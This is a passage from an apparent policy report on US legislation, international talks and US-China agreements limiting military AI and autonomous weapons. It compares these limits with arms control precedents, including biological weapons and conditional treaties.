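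The House committee went further on targeting software. Its proposal would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, including the use of AI to generate target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change". Like Schiff's bill, the proposal would cover software that only suggests targets.

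A subcommittee's draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included provisions on both deploying models rapidly and reporting AI incidents. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid, though both were trying to check the Pentagon's power.

In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the leaders of both armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported limits by citing Vice President JD Vance's calls to keep decisions about life and death in human hands. The group argued that safeguards would preserve America's "moral authority and decisiveness". It had some reason to expect Republican support, but Vance's general principle doesn't settle whether a person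 must approve each strike or only the mission.

In October, Banks and Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A company would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if somebody stole a model's weights, and within seven days if it found a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information it had given was still accurate.

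Banks supported the bill because "our adversaries are working just as quickly to steal our most sensitive technology". Gillibrand argued that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Both senators could vote for the bill because it restricts suppliers but lets the Pentagon choose how to use their models. It would give officials better warning of a faulty model but would not stop them from using that model on Americans' records.

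### The texts of 8 December

The defence bill moved slowly after June. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 votes to nine, with Gillibrand, Kelly and Slotkin among the nine Democrats opposed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Their votes are poor evidence of their views on its AI rules, because the bill also authorised about $1.15 trillion in spending. The House voted down the rules for debate and on 13 July let that result stand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's.

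On 8 December the House and Senate each released a text of the FY2027 defence authorisation bill, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House text runs to 4,110 pages. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government beyond that Friday. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one in some form.

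The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has sections on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, the level of autonomy required of uncrewed ships, and a trial of software that protects the data in AI systems. Judging by their titles, these sections concern equipment and security more than forbidden uses.

It was unclear on 8 December whether either text kept the Senate committee's rules on human judgment, its incident repository, or its bans on using AI for nuclear launch decisions and domestic surveillance. If negotiators dropped them, the Pentagon would keep setting most of its own limits. If they kept the surveillance ban with the broad exception in the Coons-Reed bill, Congress would forbid such surveillance in principle but leave government lawyers to decide what the ban covered.

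| Date | Decision | What it gave to speed | What it gave to limits | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Pentagon AI principles | Backing for faster adoption | Human responsibility, testing and a means of shutdown | Partly reflected in statute; weight inside the Pentagon uncertain |
| October 2022 | Biden's chip export controls | Slower progress for Chinese developers | Left American usage limits alone | Loosened and tightened since |
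| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum | Orders to adopt frontier models | Nine banned uses | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| December 2025 | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Easier experiments with AI | Notice of weapons waivers; model assessments by 2028 | Law |
| January 2026 | Hegseth's AI strategy | New models within 30 days; "any lawful use" contracts | Nothing beyond existing law | In force |
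| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on frontier models | Earlier government access | Voluntary tests of cyber capabilities | In force |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump's national security memorandum | Wide access to models "without delay" | Existing law, testing and a new weapons directive | In force |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's defence bill | A policy to "maximize uses" | Means of intervention, an incident repository, and bans on nuclear launch decisions and some surveillance | Not law; survival in the final text unclear |
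| By mid-October 2026 | House defence bill | A year for the Pentagon to revise its own policy | Named commanders; wider rules for targeting software | Not law; survival in the final text unclear |
| October 2026 | Banks-Gillibrand bill | No restriction on military use | Security reports from large suppliers | Proposed |

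## Whether rivals can agree on shared limits

If China accepted and kept the same limit as the United States, competition with China would no longer be much of a reason to oppose that limit. So far the two governments have agreed only on limits they had little reason to break, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. They are unlikely to agree soon on a binding limit for autonomous weapons, because the United States and Russia resist one and nobody has a reliable way to check what a weapon's software does.

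### Declarations since 2023

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not joined them. Neither leader offered inspections, but there was little need for them, because a leader who let software launch nuclear missiles would be giving away his own power. The agreement leaves out a lot, including the use of AI to hunt for the other country's missile submarines or to warn leaders of an attack. A false warning could still lead a person to order a launch.

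Wider declarations have lost support among the great powers. In 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI that is not legally binding. It asks governments to review weapons for legality, test them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and be able to switch systems off. The Netherlands and South Korea also began a series of summits on responsible military AI, each producing a voluntary text.

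| Text | Countries that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the texts. At A Coruña, in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved quickly. That may explain some of the refusals. But the texts had also become more detailed, and relations between Washington and its European allies had worsened, so it is hard to say how much rivalry with China mattered.

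### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule.

In early September 2026 an expert group met in Geneva to finish a draft. The United States and Russia forced the group to drop a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Over about 15 hours they also removed a requirement that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarizes the same Post report. The Pentagon already tests weapons for reliability under its own directive, so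 the United States probably objected to accepting an international standard that a later administration could not change alone.

The members met again from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, which most of them wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group that supports a treaty, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning it still told members to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the members have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, which need not be binding.

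Russia did most of the blocking in November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for a compromise. But the United States did not want to be bound either. It suggested taking five years to settle a mandate and largely favours letting each country set its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

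China was willing to accept a new protocol, which is evidence against the claim that Beijing will never agree to limits. But China may have risked very little by offering. A treaty built on its narrow 2018 definition, which excludes any drone that an operator can recall, would ban almost nothing the PLA is likely to field. China could also expect Russia or the United States to block anything stricter. American negotiators could have tested the offer by proposing a broader definition and seeing whether China still supported a protocol.

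Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could now write one elsewhere, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never did. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would do nothing to settle the American debate.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the two governments announced new channels for dialogue. Specialists wrote about the channels' "uncertain promise" in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Before the second meeting, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the two sides to work on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly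 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments would need such definitions before they could agree on limits.

The September summit in Washington produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

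A channel of this kind could be useful even without any shared limit. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship whose cargo a chatbot misidentified in spring 2026, an officer could have used the channel to tell Beijing that a software error had led to the boarding and that it was not the start of a blockade. Beijing might not have believed this, since a government that had deliberately ordered a boarding might offer the same excuse.

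The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came closest to a limit on weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to stay "under human control" and for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks, but there is no mention of a military agreement. By contrast, both governments had announced the nuclear commitment after the 2024 meeting in Peru.

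Even on Bessent's account, the agreement would allow nearly everything in dispute. A president's order to start a campaign would count as human involvement in launching it, even if he then sent thousands of drones to choose their own targets. One drone attacking one tank probably wouldn't count as a "major" operation. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

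Supporters of limits can cite Bessent's remark that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. The administration evidently accepts that some limits can survive the rivalry. Beijing may also want more of them. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said China refuses to engage on nuclear arms control and missile defence but seems "more interested in the case of AI". He thinks the Chinese see a gap that may favour the United States. If so, Washington has more to bargain with now than it would after China caught up, and China has a reason to propose limits that slow the leader down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

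### Why limits on software are hard to check

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted large objects. A missile silo takes months to build, and a satellite can photograph it. An AI model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. An officer could delete the model before an inspection and copy it back afterwards.

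Chinese inspectors could visit an American base and confirm that the drones they see wait for an operator's approval before each attack. But that behaviour may depend on a single setting, which a technician could change on every drone the next morning. The hardware would look the same, because a drone that an operator controls by radio needs the same cameras, motors and explosives as one that controls itself.

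Many of these models also have civilian uses. A program that picks out vehicles in aerial video can count lorries at a port or find tanks, and a model that plans a retailer's deliveries can plan an army's. A country could hardly ban such models without damaging its economy, so an agreement has to limit how the armed forces use them, which is much harder to observe than whether the armed forces have them.

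Inspectors could learn more by examining the software itself, but few armed forces would allow it, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating might also weaken a country that was complying. For example, a Chinese engineer who studied an American targeting model might discover that it mistakes milk tankers for missile launchers, and the PLA could then exploit the error.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's command. The military would keep the record secret but publish its hash, a short code calculated from the record that would change if anyone altered the record. If a drone hit a bus, investigators could demand the record and recalculate the code. A match would prove that nobody had edited the record since the attack, but not that the record was true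 to begin with or that every drone had kept one.

Some limits are much easier to check because they concern where weapons go or how many there are.

| Limit | What a rival could observe | How a cheat might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep uncrewed ships away from the other side's fleet | Their positions, by radar and satellite | With difficulty |
| Cap the number of large uncrewed aircraft | Factories and airfields | Hangars and underground bases |
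| Cap the computing power used to train models | Large data centres and their power supply | Many smaller sites, or rented computing abroad |
| Have a person approve each strike | Very little before a war | A change of software |
| Do not use AI for mass domestic surveillance | Very little from outside | Secret databases |

The rule on ships resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would not harass each other or simulate attacks. Each navy could see for itself whether the other complied, and officers met every year to go over complaints. A similar agreement for drones in the Taiwan Strait looks achievable and would make accidents less likely, but it would not limit how those drones chose targets in a war.

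Neither of Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, is among the easy cases in the table. This is a serious obstacle to a shared limit on autonomous weapons, but it hardly matters for surveillance, because courts and Congress are better placed than foreign inspectors to enforce a ban.

### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States has given up a class of weapons before without waiting for its rival. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research to defence. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use in battle, since wind and sunlight affect where germs travel and how long they live. Nixon could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

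The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Soviet leaders soon began a large secret expansion of their programme. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly did civilian work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

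In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

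People who want fewer restrictions on military AI can learn a good deal from the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on a huge scale and kept the details hidden for about 15 years, using civilian laboratories as cover. Software is easier to hide than a factory full of fermenters, and an AI company offers better cover than a vaccine institute because its ordinary product may need no conversion for military use. American restraint also did not bring about Soviet restraint. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their disused sites in December 1991.

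Supporters of limits can point out that the cheating gained the Soviet Union little. It never used the weapons against the United States, which never needed to restart its own programme. Nixon also saved money and avoided perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer enemies might have copied. He had judged the limit by what the American military would lose, and he seems to have been right about that. Supporters can also cite Alibek's tour, which suggests that letting Soviet scientists see the empty laboratories in the 1970s might have removed one of their reasons to continue.

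Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons succeeded through luck as well as judgment, since nobody knows how the Soviet programme would have affected a major war. Autonomous weapons also differ from germs in the respect that mattered most to Nixon. Armies already use drones every day, and they would gain a great deal from drones that kept working when an enemy jammed the radio. A threat of nuclear retaliation might deter an anthrax attack on a city, but no president would credibly threaten it over a drone swarm that sank a destroyer. Renouncing autonomous weapons with only a rival's signed promise in return would therefore be a much bigger gamble than Nixon took.

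Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have allowed visits to laboratories, arguing that the visits would expose secrets from drug companies and defensive research without catching determined cheats. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same objection.

### Limits that lapse if a rival breaks them

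The United States could take a middle course between trusting China and abandoning a limit by promising to keep the limit only as long as China does. It would give up less than under a permanent ban, and China would have a reason to comply.

Governments have used such conditions before. Many countries that signed the 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and fear of retaliation is one reason the European powers did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but agreed that the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan refused to join. Japan refused, and the new American ships got 16-inch guns because their designers had planned turrets that could take either size. Britain had ordered 14-inch guns early to save time, so it had to build five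 battleships with them.

The Pentagon could prepare in a similar way for a limit on autonomous weapons, by developing and testing them without putting them in service. This would also give engineers time to make the weapons reliable. But the better prepared the Pentagon was, the more its programme would look like cheating to the PLA, which could not easily tell a tested weapon in storage from one ready for use.

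A conditional limit deters cheating only if the other side finds out quickly. In the earlier two-by-two game, a country gains 2 points when both keep a limit and 5 when it alone drops it. If these are yearly gains, a country gains 20 points over ten years when both keep the limit. A country that cheats gains 5 points a year until its rival finds out and drops the limit too, and nothing after that. It therefore comes out ahead if it hides the cheating for more than four years, and Biopreparat stayed hidden for much longer than that.

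False accusations are just as damaging. If there is a 10% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, a limit between two honest countries has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. American analysts once believed in a missile gap that did not exist, and an official who disliked a limit would have an incentive to believe the worst about China. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the president to show the evidence to the intelligence committees and win a vote before the limit lapsed. The vote would take time, which might matter if the PLA had already used the weapons.

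Proof can take years even when the accusation is correct. In about 2008, Russia began testing a missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States publicly accused it in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Limits also tend to lapse when danger rises, even if nobody has violated them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. A US-China agreement would have the same weakness, because Russia would not be a party and already uses drones that select their own targets.

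Conditional limits on autonomous weapons are still possible despite these problems, but the better candidates are narrow limits that each side can observe, such as keeping armed drones out of a stretch of sea. A ban on mass domestic surveillance need not be conditional, because its value to Americans does not depend on what China does.
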